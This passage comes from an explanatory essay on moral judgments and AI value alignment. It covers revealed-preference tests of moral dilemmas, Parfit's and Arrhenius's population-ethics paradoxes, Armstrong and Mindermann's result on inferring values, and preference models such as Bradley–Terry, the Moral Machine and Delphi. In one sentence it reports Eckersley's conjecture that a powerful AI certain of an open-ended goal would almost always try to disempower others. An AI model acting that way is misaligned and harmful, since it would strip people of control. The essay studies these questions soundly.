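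In a related study, Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) asked people to judge the same acts in trolley-style dilemmas three times, six to eight days apart. Keswani and colleagues cite this work as evidence that moral preferences change over time. The two studies measure slightly different things. A participant who rates an act on a scale can move by a point and still think it wrong, whereas a participant choosing between two patients either switches sides or doesn't. Both studies lasted a few weeks at most, so they provide little evidence about the slower changes of mind that people might regard as moral progress.

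### A test of consistency from economics

The evidence so far makes people look rather inconsistent. However, *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) reports more consistent judgments from 1,745 American adults who answered questions about many versions of one dilemma.

*The World According to GARP* (Estrada, 2022) presents a dilemma in which one of two countries at war is certain to win. That country can keep fighting in the ordinary way, which will kill soldiers on both sides, or it can bomb the other country's civilians, which will end the war sooner. The paper compares this dilemma to those Truman and Churchill faced in the Second World War. In one version, six million soldiers will die if the winning country bombs nobody, and bombing four million civilians would save all the soldiers. Unlike the trolley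 cases, the dilemma usually allows a compromise, such as killing two million civilians and letting three million soldiers die. Participants chose the option that felt morally right in 21 versions, in which each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers.

Economists use the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference to test whether a series of choices could come from one stable ranking of the options. Choosing X when Y is available reveals that the person considers X at least as good as Y. Under the axiom, if someone's choices reveal this, either directly or through a chain of comparisons, then none of their choices may reveal that they consider Y strictly better than X. The test also assumes that saving more people of either kind is better if nothing else changes.

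Two of the 21 versions are enough to break the axiom. The options show civilians spared and soldiers saved, in millions:

| | Options | Ines's choice |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 3 and 0; 2 and 2; 1 and 4; 0 and 6 | 0 and 6 |
| Second version | 2 and 0; 1 and 3; 0 and 7 | 1 and 3 |

In the first version, Ines chooses "0 and 6" over "1 and 4". Since "1 and 4" is plainly better than "1 and 3", because it saves a million more soldiers, her choice implies that she ranks "0 and 6" above "1 and 3". In the second version, she chooses "1 and 3" over "0 and 7". Since "0 and 7" is better than "0 and 6", this choice implies the opposite ranking. Her choices therefore contradict each other, even though she never had to choose directly between "0 and 6" and "1 and 3".

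With 21 versions, such contradictions can run through long chains, and a person can commit up to 152 violations. Someone answering at random would typically commit 61. Guzmán and colleagues also simulated people who responded to the numbers as participants did on average but made each choice separately, and these simulated people typically committed 45. But 71% to 78% of the real participants, depending on how the story described the war, committed none. Most participants chose a compromise at least once, and 58% to 64% of those who did also committed no violations.

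### The rightness function

Guzmán and colleagues explain this with a "moral trade-off system". They propose that when moral considerations conflict, the mind builds a "rightness function", which rates how right every conceivable solution is. The mind separately works out which solutions are available, then picks the highest-rated of these. People are aware only of the result. The rightness function is a utility function in the sense used so far, except that the mind makes it for one situation and then discards it.

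They fitted such a function to the participants' average answers. With a little rounding, it is

rightness = √(w × civilians spared) + √((1 − w) × soldiers saved)

The weight w says how much civilians count compared with soldiers. It was about 0.61 in the basic story, where the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. It fell to 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war and rose to 0.80 when the soldiers were volunteers. This is how the function ranks the options in a version with seven million soldiers at risk, where bombing six million civilians would save them all:

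| Civilians spared and soldiers saved (millions) | Basic story | Civilians supported the war | Soldiers volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 0 | 1.91 | 1.71 | 2.19 |
| 5 and 1 | 2.37 | 2.28 | **2.45** |
| 4 and 2 | **2.45** | 2.41 | 2.42 |
| 3 and 3 | 2.43 | **2.45** | 2.32 |
| 2 and 4 | 2.35 | 2.42 | 2.16 |
| 1 and 5 | 2.18 | 2.30 | 1.89 |
| 0 and 7 | 1.65 | 1.89 | 1.18 |

Taking square roots makes compromises score higher, because the first million lives saved on either side add more rightness than the next million. The best option also shifts with the story, towards saving more of whichever group had no say in the war. Everyone in the study answered all 21 questions for two of the three stories, and 78% changed some answers between them. These changes do not make their judgments contradictory, since most people think consent matters. The answers of 69% of participants fit that view,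 in that they never chose to let more of a group die when it was unwilling than when it was willing.

Guzmán and colleagues argue that neither a rigid rule nor conscious reasoning could produce such consistent compromises. They say a person who reasoned consciously would have to check each new answer against up to 435 earlier comparisons. But a very simple rule can also produce consistent compromises. Suppose someone always sacrifices half the civilians, and spares the extra million when the number is odd. This person chooses a compromise in all 15 versions that allow one and doesn't violate the axiom in any of the 21, without remembering any earlier answers. The rule can't describe everyone, because on average people sacrificed a larger share of the civilians when each death saved more soldiers. Still, consistent answers are weak evidence about the process behind them, because different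 procedures can produce the same results, as Marr's calculators illustrate.

### Greene's objection and the reply

Guzmán and colleagues argued that their results refute Greene's dual-process theory. In 2012, Cushman and Greene had suggested that the emotional reaction against harming someone works as a demand that cannot be weighed against other values, and had called for a test. If they were right, people should either spare every civilian or save every soldier. But people who made at least one compromise chose a compromise 58% of the time when one was available.

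Greene replied in a letter, *The dual-process theory of moral judgment* (2023), that his theory allows for compromises and for judgments that depend on how many lives are at stake. He cited a 2014 paper in which he and Amitai Shenhav described how the brain might combine emotional reactions with a count of harms and benefits.

In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that he had missed their central point. They agreed that the theory could let people respond to the numbers, but their simulated participants did that too and still typically committed 45 violations. They added that the 2014 paper measured how acceptable people found extreme options and didn't explain how anyone would reach a particular compromise. They concluded that "no version" of the theory could explain consistent compromises.

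The reply is a good argument against the idea of an absolute demand, but Greene's letter doesn't seem to defend that idea. The claim about every possible version of the dual-process theory goes too far. An emotional reaction to killing civilians could set the weight w, and a conscious count of lives could supply the numbers, so a dual-process theory could contain a rightness function. The dispute is about how people produce these judgments, and the judgments are consistent whichever side is right.

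### Consistent within one kind of case

The test compares only the answers people gave to 21 versions of a single story, in one sitting of about 15 minutes. A person could pass it perfectly and still judge the war by standards that clash with their judgments about trolleys.

Some evidence suggests that many people's moral judgments contradict each other. In the basic war story, about 14% of participants spared every civilian in all 21 versions, and the rest were willing at least once to kill civilians as a means of saving a larger number of soldiers. Yet few of Hauser's respondents thought it permissible to push someone off the footbridge. These were different people answering different questions, and there may be good reasons to judge the cases differently. A government at war may be allowed to do things that a passer-by is not, and nobody in the war story has to push anyone by hand. But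 a person who gave both answers would need a reason like these to be consistent, and research on how people explain their trolley verdicts suggests that many would struggle to find one.

If the mind builds a new rightness function for every situation, those functions may not agree with each other. This would also fit the order effects. Reading about a push could change the weights a person uses in the switch case, and the person could then apply the new weights quite consistently. This is speculation, because Guzmán and colleagues did not test it, but it would explain how the same people can do so well on one test of consistency and so badly on another. Philosophers have found even sharper conflicts among judgments about how many people there should be.

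Sunstein, Kahneman, Schkade and Ritov noticed a similar pattern in American law. When they wrote, the maximum fine for a serious violation of workplace safety rules was $7,000, while breaking the law that protects wild birds could cost $25,000. Each fine may look reasonable next to others for the same sort of offence, and the conflict appears only when somebody compares the two kinds of offence.

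## Can one utility function fit judgments that conflict?

A utility function gives every outcome a number. Numbers are ordered, so the function can match a person's preferences only if those preferences are ordered too. They must be complete, meaning that for any two outcomes, the person either prefers one or considers them equally good. They must also be transitive, meaning that if the person considers X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, they consider X at least as good as Z. Course notes from Simon Fraser University state the theorem that these conditions are enough when the number of options is finite. One function that works scores each outcome by the number of outcomes it is at least as good as, counting itself.

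Suppose Ines prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A utility function that matched her preferences would need U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A), so U(A) would have to be greater than itself. Neither a more elaborate formula nor a larger neural network helps if it still gives each outcome one fixed number.

An exercise in the Simon Fraser notes shows how such preferences can lose someone money. Suppose Ines has C and will pay $1 to swap an option for one she prefers. A trader can give her B for C, then A for B, then C for A. She is back where she started with $3 less, and the trader can begin again. Offering her all three options at once doesn't resolve the conflict. According to Columbia University's *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, if someone's choices come from one ranking, an option they pick from a large set must also be among their picks from any smaller set that contains it. Whichever of the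 three Ines picks, she would reject it in one of the pairs, so her choices can't come from one ranking.

With infinitely many outcomes, even complete and transitive preferences may have no utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* gives the example of absolute priority. Suppose someone always prefers the lower risk of death, however small the difference, and considers money only when the risks are equal. A utility function would have to give each level of risk its own stretch of the number line, to fit the different sums of money, but there are more levels of risk than the line can hold separate stretches. A program can still follow this preference by storing the risk and the money as two numbers and comparing the risks first.

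A program can also reproduce Ines's circular answers. A function from cases to verdicts always exists, because it can be a table of her answers in which "A or B" gives A, "B or C" gives B, and "A or C" gives C. If her answer depends on which option she reads first, the table can include the order, and if she wavers, it can record how often she gives each answer. A utility function over outcomes is much more constrained, because it must produce all her verdicts from one number per outcome. So a program could predict people's moral judgments very well even if no utility function fits them.

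### The mere addition paradox

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit presented the mere addition paradox, a set of moral judgments that many people find compelling and that seem to form a cycle. Here is a version with three possible populations. A life with a welfare of 0 is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and any life above 0 is worth living.

| Population | Who exists | Total welfare | Average welfare |
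|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| A+ | 100 people at 10 and 100 at 4 | 1,400 | 7 |
| B | 200 people at 8 | 1,600 | 8 |

A+ contains everyone in A, just as well off, plus 100 more people with lives worth living. Adding them doesn't seem to make things worse, so A+ seems at least as good as A. B has as many people as A+, with higher total and average welfare and no inequality, so B seems better than A+. But someone who cares more about the quality of lives than their number will judge A better than B, so the three judgments form a cycle.

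With these numbers, it is fairly easy to give up the judgment that A is better than B, since lives at 8 are nearly as good as lives at 10. But we can repeat the two steps. Starting from B, we add 200 people at 3.2, then level everyone at 6.4. Each round doubles the population and cuts welfare by a fifth. After 21 rounds there are about 210 million people, each with a welfare of 0.09, and total welfare has risen from 1,000 to about 19 million. The "Repugnant Conclusion" is Parfit's name for the claim that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a population of at least ten billion excellent lives.

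Each of the obvious utility functions contradicts one of the judgments. Total welfare ranks B first and leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. Average welfare ranks A first but A+ last, so it implies that adding people with good lives makes things worse. More strangely, it implies that adding one person in torment, at −200, to population A is better than adding the 100 people at 4, because the first lowers the average to 7.9 and the second lowers it to 7.

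### Arrhenius's impossibility theorems

As Spears and Budolfson note in *Repugnant conclusions*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proved in 1989 that any plausible ranking must either imply the Repugnant Conclusion or violate one of the other two judgments. A critic could still reject the step from A to A+ because it creates inequality. But suppose the original 100 people's welfare also rises to 11 when the others are added. Anyone who still thinks A+ is worse must then accept that it is worse even though everyone in A would be better off. B is still better than this version of A+ in total welfare, average welfare and equality.

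The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has shown that even weaker judgments conflict. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy all five of these conditions:

- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than everyone in the other, that population is better.
- Giving enough people excellent lives instead of lives barely worth living is at least as good as making one other person slightly better off.
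- Raising enough of the worst-off people to a certain level can make up for a slight loss that brings one of the best-off people down to it.
- There is some amount of suffering so bad that adding any number of people with lives worth living is at least as good as adding the people who suffer that much.
- Whatever population already exists, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives along with any number of lives barely worth living.

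Ranking by total welfare violates the last condition. A hundred people at welfare 10 have a total of 1,000, while a population of 1,000 people at −10 and 200,000 people at 0.1 has a total of 10,000, so the function ranks the second population higher. Enough barely good lives will outweigh any number of terrible ones. Arrhenius calls the corresponding claim the Very Repugnant Conclusion, and thinks that even people who accept the Repugnant Conclusion may reject this one, since they may give more weight to suffering than to happiness.

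Each condition permits a modest exchange, and Arrhenius's proof chains many such exchanges together until they contradict another condition. *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* tabulates six theorems of this kind. All six use the first condition on the list, which is very hard to deny.

### Eckersley's argument against giving AI a utility function

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argued from these theorems that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a utility function. Eckersley's examples include autonomous weapons and systems that divide doctors' time and money among patients. Britain's National Health Service already uses a single number in such decisions, the quality-adjusted life year, which counts the years of life gained and weights each by how good it is. According to Eckersley,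 the theorems apply to this measure and to any program that uses it.

A programmer might try to combine the competing goals in one formula, such as total welfare plus 1,000 times average welfare. This formula scores A at 11,000 and B at 9,600, so it protects the quality of life in a village of 100. In a city with a thousand times as many people, A scores 1,010,000 and B scores 1,608,000. The formula now favours the larger population because the average barely affects the scores.

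A program that learns the function from people has the same problem, because those people have the conflicting intuitions too. If it has to give each outcome one number, it must override some of their answers. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build a program to reject any particular condition while people disagree so much about which one to reject.

The theorems apply to people as well as machines, however. A hospital committee that ranked every possible population would also violate one of the conditions, and Eckersley extends the argument to rigid bureaucracies. Many decisions about lives don't change how many people will exist. For example, choosing which of two patients gets a kidney may conflict with someone's idea of fairness, but these theorems don't show that it must. Eckersley expects similar conflicts among freedom, knowledge, fairness and other goods, and points to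 impossibility results about fairness. That seems plausible, but each set of goods would need its own proof.

Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that a powerful AI system that is certain of an open-ended goal will almost always try to disempower others, while one that is uncertain of its goal will do so only if those others threaten a wide range of goals.

### Telling values from mistakes

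When someone's judgments conflict, one of them may be a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer can't tell which one from the person's behavior without further assumptions, even if the observer can already predict everything the person will do.

They split the explanation of a choice into a set of values and a way of turning values into choices. The second part, which they call the planner, contains all the person's biases and errors. The observer sees only the result. Suppose that whenever Ines has to choose between two patients, she gives the kidney to the younger one. At least three explanations fit:

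| Values | Planner | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for choosing the younger patient, 0 for the older | Always picks the act with the highest value | Younger |
| −1 for choosing the younger patient, 0 for the older | Always picks the act with the lowest value | Younger |
| 0 for both | Picks the younger patient out of habit, whatever the values | Younger |

A machine that tried to help Ines would do opposite things depending on whether it accepted the top explanation or the middle one, and nothing she does can show which is right. Whatever the machine does, some set of values fits her behaviour and, judged by those values, the machine loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

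Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit the data equally well, doesn't help either. A few extra lines turn a program that predicts Ines's choices into any of the three explanations. Turning a realistic account of her into its opposite also takes very little code, since one only has to reverse both the values and the planner.

The realistic account is probably much longer than any of the three, because it has to specify how she goes wrong and by how much. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human values and errors would have to include many details like that. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of the argument is a conjecture.

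It is implausible that Ines gets everything backwards, but more plausible explanations can be just as hard to tell apart. People who refuse to push the man off the footbridge may care about not attacking people and be applying that value correctly, or they may care only about how many people survive and be misled by a learned aversion to shoving. Singer's view is closer to the second explanation, and many of his critics would accept the first. If both explanations predict the same verdicts, collecting more verdicts won't settle the dispute.

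Breaking the tie requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to value or what counts as a mistake. Fitting methods commonly assume that people usually choose what they value most and sometimes slip at random. This rules out the perfectly mistaken Ines, but it treats every systematic bias as a value. If people tend to favour whichever patient they read about first, a program using only this assumption would count a patient's being listed first as something people value. Its makers could add the assumption that the order of the descriptions never matters morally. Most people would agree with that, but the makers wouldn't have learned it from the choices.

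A program could also use people's judgments about each other's mistakes. These judgments often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that people share assumptions they didn't get from observation. The program could also give special weight to what people say they regret. But saying "I was wrong" is also behaviour, so the program would have to assume that people are usually sincere and right about themselves.

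The top row of the table also shows why a function that records someone's verdicts always exists. The function assigns 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to anything else. It would fit Ines's circular preferences too, because it scores acts in particular situations rather than outcomes.

### When one person has several priorities

Asking people to compare two options at a time can also miss some of their values entirely. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person who has several priorities for how an automated rule should work but no single ranking that combines them. Such a person might want the rule to save as many people as possible, protect family members and share benefits fairly.

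Suppose Ines is helping to design a rule for handing out two food parcels, each of which can go to her brother or to a stranger. She gives fairness a weight of 0.9 and family a weight of 0.1. The fairness score is 1 if each person gets a parcel and 0 otherwise, and the family score is the share of the parcels that goes to her brother:

| Rule | Fairness | Family | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
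| One parcel each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Both to her brother | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Both to the stranger | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher asks Ines who should get the first parcel. Fairness favours her brother if the stranger is getting the second parcel, and the stranger if her brother is getting it. Ines doesn't know who is getting the second parcel, so these considerations cancel out, and her mild preference for family decides the answer. The same happens when the researcher asks about the second parcel. A program that learned from her answers would give both parcels to her brother, which scores 0.10 instead of 0.95.

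Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels out like this in every comparison, no number of comparisons can reveal its weight. The parcel example is extreme, since real participants may guess or ask what will happen to the second parcel. But a priority that only partly cancels out can still mislead the program and even produce circular answers. Some contradictions researchers find in people's choices may therefore come from asking about one case at a time. Asking Ines to compare whole rules would reveal her preference at once.

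The researcher's question can also force people to give an answer they don't have. Flanigan and Si add up the evidence for each option separately. In their example, someone must choose between saving their mother and saving 1,000 strangers. If family and numbers each have a weight of 0.5, and each fully supports a different option, both options score 0.5. If the choice is whether a trolley should hit an old sandwich or a plastic bag, both options score 0. The difference is zero in both cases. A standard preference model, a statistical model fitted to people's choices, therefore treats both as a toss-up, even though the person is torn in the first case and doesn't care in the second.

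Flanigan and Si also examined transcripts of interviews with 20 people who had talked through three choices between kidney patients. They found signs of indecision, such as going back and forth, hedging or saying the choice was hard, in 18 of the 20. People hedge a lot in ordinary speech, so this is only modest evidence that the interviewees couldn't decide.

The value lost by forcing an answer depends on how people choose when they are torn. In simulations with five features per candidate, the learned rule lost an average of 0.5% of the available value if people tossed a coin, and 2.6% if they favoured whoever was most like themselves. In the worst single decision, the losses were 21% and 39%, respectively.

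The program learned faster when the simulated people could say they were undecided. In one typical setting, it lost an average of 0.03% of the available value after 25 questions, compared with 1.2% when people were forced to choose. This was true even though the forced answers fit the program's assumptions exactly. Distinguishing between being torn and not caring made almost no difference. Real people may be less helpful, because they can also say "undecided" to avoid thinking.

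Many researchers who want AI systems to follow human values overlook these problems. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on the subject and found that most didn't define values and used preferences heavily as a stand-in.

### Ways to repair the conflict

The most direct way to resolve the conflict is to reject one of the judgments. Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion, and there is some reason to distrust the intuition against it. The survey about drowning birds suggests that people may not grasp the difference between 100 people and 210 million. The Very Repugnant Conclusion is harder to accept because it also implies that enough barely good lives can make up for any amount of torment. Still, rejecting a judgment makes a utility function possible. The theorems show that every such function has an unwelcome implication,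 but these implications may not be equally bad.

One could also give up transitivity, which Rocché's *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction* lists among the conflicting claims. This would keep all three judgments about A, A+ and B, but it would mean giving up the utility function and finding another way to choose when A, A+ and B are all available.

A less drastic repair is to let an outcome's value depend on the alternatives. In a choice between A+ and B, the extra 100 people exist either way, and they are better off in B, at 8 instead of 4. In a choice between A and B, they exist only if B is chosen, so choosing A deprives nobody. B could therefore deserve a higher value in the first choice than in the second, and the cycle would disappear.

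If every detail of a question may change the value of an outcome, the function will fit any set of answers but be useless for predicting answers to new cases. Somebody has to decide which details matter. It seems reasonable to include where the other food parcel goes and to exclude the order in which a researcher lists the options.

One could use a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Many philosophers think rational people don't need complete preferences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*. Most decision theorists add that it should be possible to fill in the gaps without creating a contradiction. This requirement rules out cycles but allows some partial orderings.

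Eckersley proves that leaving one pair unranked isn't enough to break a cycle. If A+ is at least as good as A, and B is better than A+, then B is better than A by transitivity, so one can't leave A and B unranked. At least two of the three comparisons must be dropped. For example, one could keep the judgment that B is better than A+ and leave A unranked against both.

Parfit came to favour a solution of this kind. He argued that it makes sense to ask whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius, but that the answer can't be precise, and at best they were "imprecisely equally" great. He applied this idea to the step from A+ to B. In his version, the best lives fall from 101 to 99 while the worst rise from 95 to 99. He proposed that B isn't better than A+, because the best things in life would be slightly worse in B, and that the two are only imprecisely equal. He admitted that this was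 hard to believe, but he found the Repugnant Conclusion much harder to believe.

Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, replies that lives can get worse without losing the best things in them. Sixty splendid years followed by twenty years of horrible suffering might add up to a life barely worth living. If the lives in the sequence get worse only because they contain more suffering, no loss of quality conflicts with the gain in welfare, and Parfit's reason for imprecision no longer applies. Arrhenius's 2011 theorem also covers rankings that leave some pairs of populations unranked, because several of its conditions require one population to be at least as good as another. Leaving such a pair unranked violates the condition, though this does seem a milder failure than ranking the pair the wrong way round.

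A machine with a partial ordering still has to decide what to do when it can't rank its options. Eckersley suggests that it could ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better option or do nothing, but concedes that none is ideal. Doing nothing also has consequences, and they may be among the outcomes the machine can't rank.

A machine could also keep several complete rankings and give each a probability. Suppose it gives a third to each of B > A+ > A, A > B > A+, and A+ > A > B, where ">" means "is better than". Each of the three conflicting judgments is true in two of these rankings, so the machine can give each a probability of two thirds without contradiction. No other choice of probabilities would raise all three, because every ranking contradicts at least one of the judgments, and so their probabilities of being wrong add up to at least 1. By the same reasoning, in any cycle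 of n judgments, at least one has a probability of 1/n or more of being wrong, which is Eckersley's second uncertainty theorem.

The limit becomes less demanding as the cycle gets longer. Getting from A to 210 million barely good lives takes 21 rounds, or 42 steps, and the judgment that A is better than the final population closes the cycle. Someone could be almost 98% sure of each of these 43 judgments without being inconsistent. The paradox may seem so hard to escape partly because consistency requires so little doubt about any single step.

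The machine still needs a sensible way to use the probabilities. If it always took the more probable winner of each pair, it would choose A+ over A, B over A+, and A over B, which is the same cycle as before. If it averaged the scores from several utility functions, weighted by their probabilities, the average would also be a utility function, and the theorems would apply to it. Eckersley proposes acting only when one option is the most likely to be best by some margin, and otherwise asking for supervision. If each ranking has a probability of one third, A, A+ and B are equally likely to be best, so the machine would ask for supervision.

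The person it asks may have no ready answer either. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described how people might work one out through reflective equilibrium. Someone who noticed the cycle would adjust their principles and judgments to each other, revising whichever seemed least secure. The judgments that survived could then be counted as values and the rest as mistakes. Counting them this way is itself a normative assumption, but an attractive one because people would be correcting their own judgments.

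Armstrong and Mindermann list reflective equilibrium among several proposals that remain "underdefined and disputed". Reflective equilibrium doesn't specify how to weigh a firm intuition against a plausible principle, so two people who start with the same judgments may end up with different ones. The order of the cases might also matter, as it did for the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested, although they had far less time to reflect than Rawls had in mind. Reflection also may not produce a complete ranking. Ines might think about A and B for years, reject every principle that would rank them, and still not know which is better.

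## How can a program learn moral judgments from human data?

A program can learn to predict people's moral judgments even if nobody has resolved the conflicts among them. The basic method is the same for a short formula and a large neural network. Researchers collect people's answers to a set of cases. They then choose a formula that uses adjustable numbers to turn the description of a case into a probability for each possible answer. A computer searches for the numbers that make the collected answers most probable, and the researchers use the finished formula to predict answers to new cases.

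### Pairwise comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

Much of the data consists of pairwise comparisons. The standard preference model for them is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a score, and the larger the gap between two scores, the more reliably people choose the higher one. If the score is a weighted sum of the option's features, the model becomes

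ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁ × (difference in feature 1) + w₂ × (difference in feature 2) + …

Here p is the probability that someone chooses A over B, and each w is the weight of a feature. The left side is the log odds, which is 0 when both choices are equally likely and positive when A is more likely.

Suppose a lifeboat crew can reach only one of two sinking boats. Boat A carries four adults and boat B carries two children. Each person has a weight of 0.85, and each child has an additional weight of 1. Boat A has two more people and two fewer children, so the log odds of choosing it are 0.85 × 2 − 1 × 2 = −0.3. The probability of choosing it is therefore 1 / (1 + e^0.3), or about 0.43. With a fifth adult on boat A, the log odds rise to 0.55 and the probability rises to about 0.63.

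The program chooses the weights that make people's answers most probable. Suppose ten people compare two boats that are alike except that A carries one more adult, and seven of them choose A. With a weight of 0, each answer has a probability of one half, and the ten answers together have a probability of about 0.0010. A weight of 0.85 raises the probability of choosing A to 0.7, and the ten answers then have a probability of 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or about 0.0022. A weight of 2.2 raises the probability of choosing A to 0.9, but the probability of the ten answers falls to about 0.0005. The best weight is about 0.85. When there are many features, the program searches for all the weights at once.

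The fitted score is a utility function, so the model can't reproduce circular preferences, and it needs extra terms for features that interact.

A gap between two scores measures how reliably people choose one option over the other, which can differ from how much is at stake. Nearly everyone would rather save 1,001 people than 1,000, although only one life depends on the choice. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) criticises a project that used such scores as weights to break ties when matching kidney donors with patients. The paper points out that if people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that the young patient is nine times as valuable.

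### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a driverless car whose brakes have failed and asks them to choose between two outcomes. In one dilemma, the car can stay on course and kill three elderly pedestrians crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its three passengers, a child and two adults. The dilemmas use twenty kinds of character, who differ in age, gender, fitness, social status and species. They also vary in whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians have a green light. By October 2017, more than three million people had given over 30 million answers.

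*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) fits a model to some of these answers. The model counts the characters that each choice would save and converts the counts into 18 features that are more abstract, so a female doctor counts towards both "female" and "doctor". Each outcome's score is a weighted sum of these features, and the difference between the two scores determines the probability of each choice, as in the lifeboat example.

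One set of weights for everybody would hide people's disagreements, but a session contains only 13 dilemmas, too few to estimate 18 weights reliably for one person. Kim and colleagues therefore used a hierarchical Bayesian model. It assumes that each person's weights vary around the average of a group, such as a country, and it estimates the person's weights and the group's together.

Suppose one woman's own answers suggest that she gives a weight of 2 to saving a child, but this estimate is shaky and has a variance of 1. The average weight in her country is 0.8, and people there vary around it with a variance of 0.25. The model combines the two figures, trusting each in proportion to 1 divided by its variance. Her estimated weight is then roughly

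(2 × 1 + 0.8 × 4) / (1 + 4) = 1.04

As she answers more questions, the variance of her own figure shrinks and the estimate moves towards that figure. The model also learns which weights are correlated. If people who give a high weight to infants usually give a high weight to pregnant women, her answer about an infant helps predict her answer about a pregnant woman.

Kim and colleagues fitted the model to the first eight answers of up to 128 people and used it to predict each person's other five. It did better than models with one set of weights for everybody and a model that treated each person separately. Its predictions improved as the researchers added people, but the separate model's didn't, because that model doesn't use one person's answers to predict another's.

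Kim and colleagues also found, in 22,451 answers from 1,727 Americans, that people took longer over dilemmas for which the model gave the two choices nearly equal probabilities. They saw this as evidence that the model represents how people resolve dilemmas, but the evidence is weak, since almost any way of deciding would take longer when the considerations are closely balanced.

### Combining many people's judgments by voting

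A self-driving car can't follow everyone's choice when people disagree, so Noothigattu and colleagues designed a system that combines people's judgments into one decision. They used about 18.3 million Moral Machine comparisons from 1.3 million people, or about 14 per person, and fitted a separate set of weights for each person. They used the Thurstone–Mosteller model of preferences, which is closely related to Bradley–Terry and assumes that the random variation in people's judgments follows a bell curve.

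The system next averages everyone's weights into a single model. It does this before any dilemma arises, because a car with failed brakes would not have time to run 1.3 million models. When a dilemma arises, the system can use the averaged model to predict how many voters would rank the options in each possible order, and could then hold an election with those predicted ballots.

The election is unnecessary. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the option with the highest average score always wins or ties for first place under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking. Most familiar rules meet these conditions, including counting first choices and awarding points for each place. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) found that the same option also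 wins when one option is defined as beating another if a majority prefers it.

But these results apply to the averaged model, and the real voters may disagree with it. Suppose three voters compare A with B, and A's score exceeds B's by 1 for two of them but falls short by 3 for the third. Two of the three prefer A, but the average difference is −1/3, so the system chooses B. Unlike in most elections, a person whose answers consistently and firmly favor one side therefore has more influence than a person who wavers.

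Averaging also combines everyone's judgments into one utility function, which has to override some of them. But under some voting rules, it gives the system what Noothigattu and colleagues call stability, meaning that an option that wins among five will still win if two of the losers drop out.

The proposal drew on work by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, who suggested that many people's moral views combined might be better than any one person's, because individual mistakes would cancel out. This is plausible for mistakes that differ from person to person, but if most of the voters share a prejudice, the average will contain it too.

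### Using a neural network to improve a formula

Both of these models add up features that researchers chose, and either could miss something important. A neural network can learn combinations of features that nobody listed, but a psychologist can't interpret its millions of numbers. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) proposed using neural networks to improve models like these two, and tried the idea on the Moral Machine data. They developed it further in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019).

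Suppose a simple formula predicts that 60% of people would swerve in a certain dilemma, but only two of the five people who saw it chose to swerve. The formula may be wrong, or the difference may be due to chance. Even if 60% is correct, two or fewer out of five people will swerve about 32% of the time. A researcher who tried to explain every such discrepancy would mostly be explaining chance variation.

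A network trained on a very large number of answers has also learned from similar dilemmas, so its prediction is a better guide than those five people's answers. If the network predicts 59%, the researcher can ignore the discrepancy. If it predicts 35%, the formula is probably missing something. The researcher then looks for what the dilemmas on which the formula and the network disagree have in common, adds a term for it, and repeats until the formula predicts almost as well as the network.

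This is a practical way to find interactions like the one between taking a bicycle and having permission. It still needs a person who can recognise what a group of dilemmas has in common, and it can only find patterns in features that differ between the dilemmas, so it could not learn how people judge a broken promise from the Moral Machine dilemmas.

### Delphi

Delphi is a program that gives a short moral verdict on almost any situation described in English, so nobody has to list the relevant features first. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington put it online in 2021. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues published the full account in 2025 as *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*.

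Delphi's developers took their approach from a procedure that Rawls proposed in 1951. A philosopher would present many moral cases to many people, collect their judgments and look for patterns. Rawls hoped to state these patterns as general principles and apply them to new cases. He never carried this out, and it would hardly have been practical at the time. Delphi follows the first half of the procedure on a huge scale and extends the patterns to new cases. But the patterns stay inside a neural network, so the program doesn't provide the stated principles that Rawls wanted.

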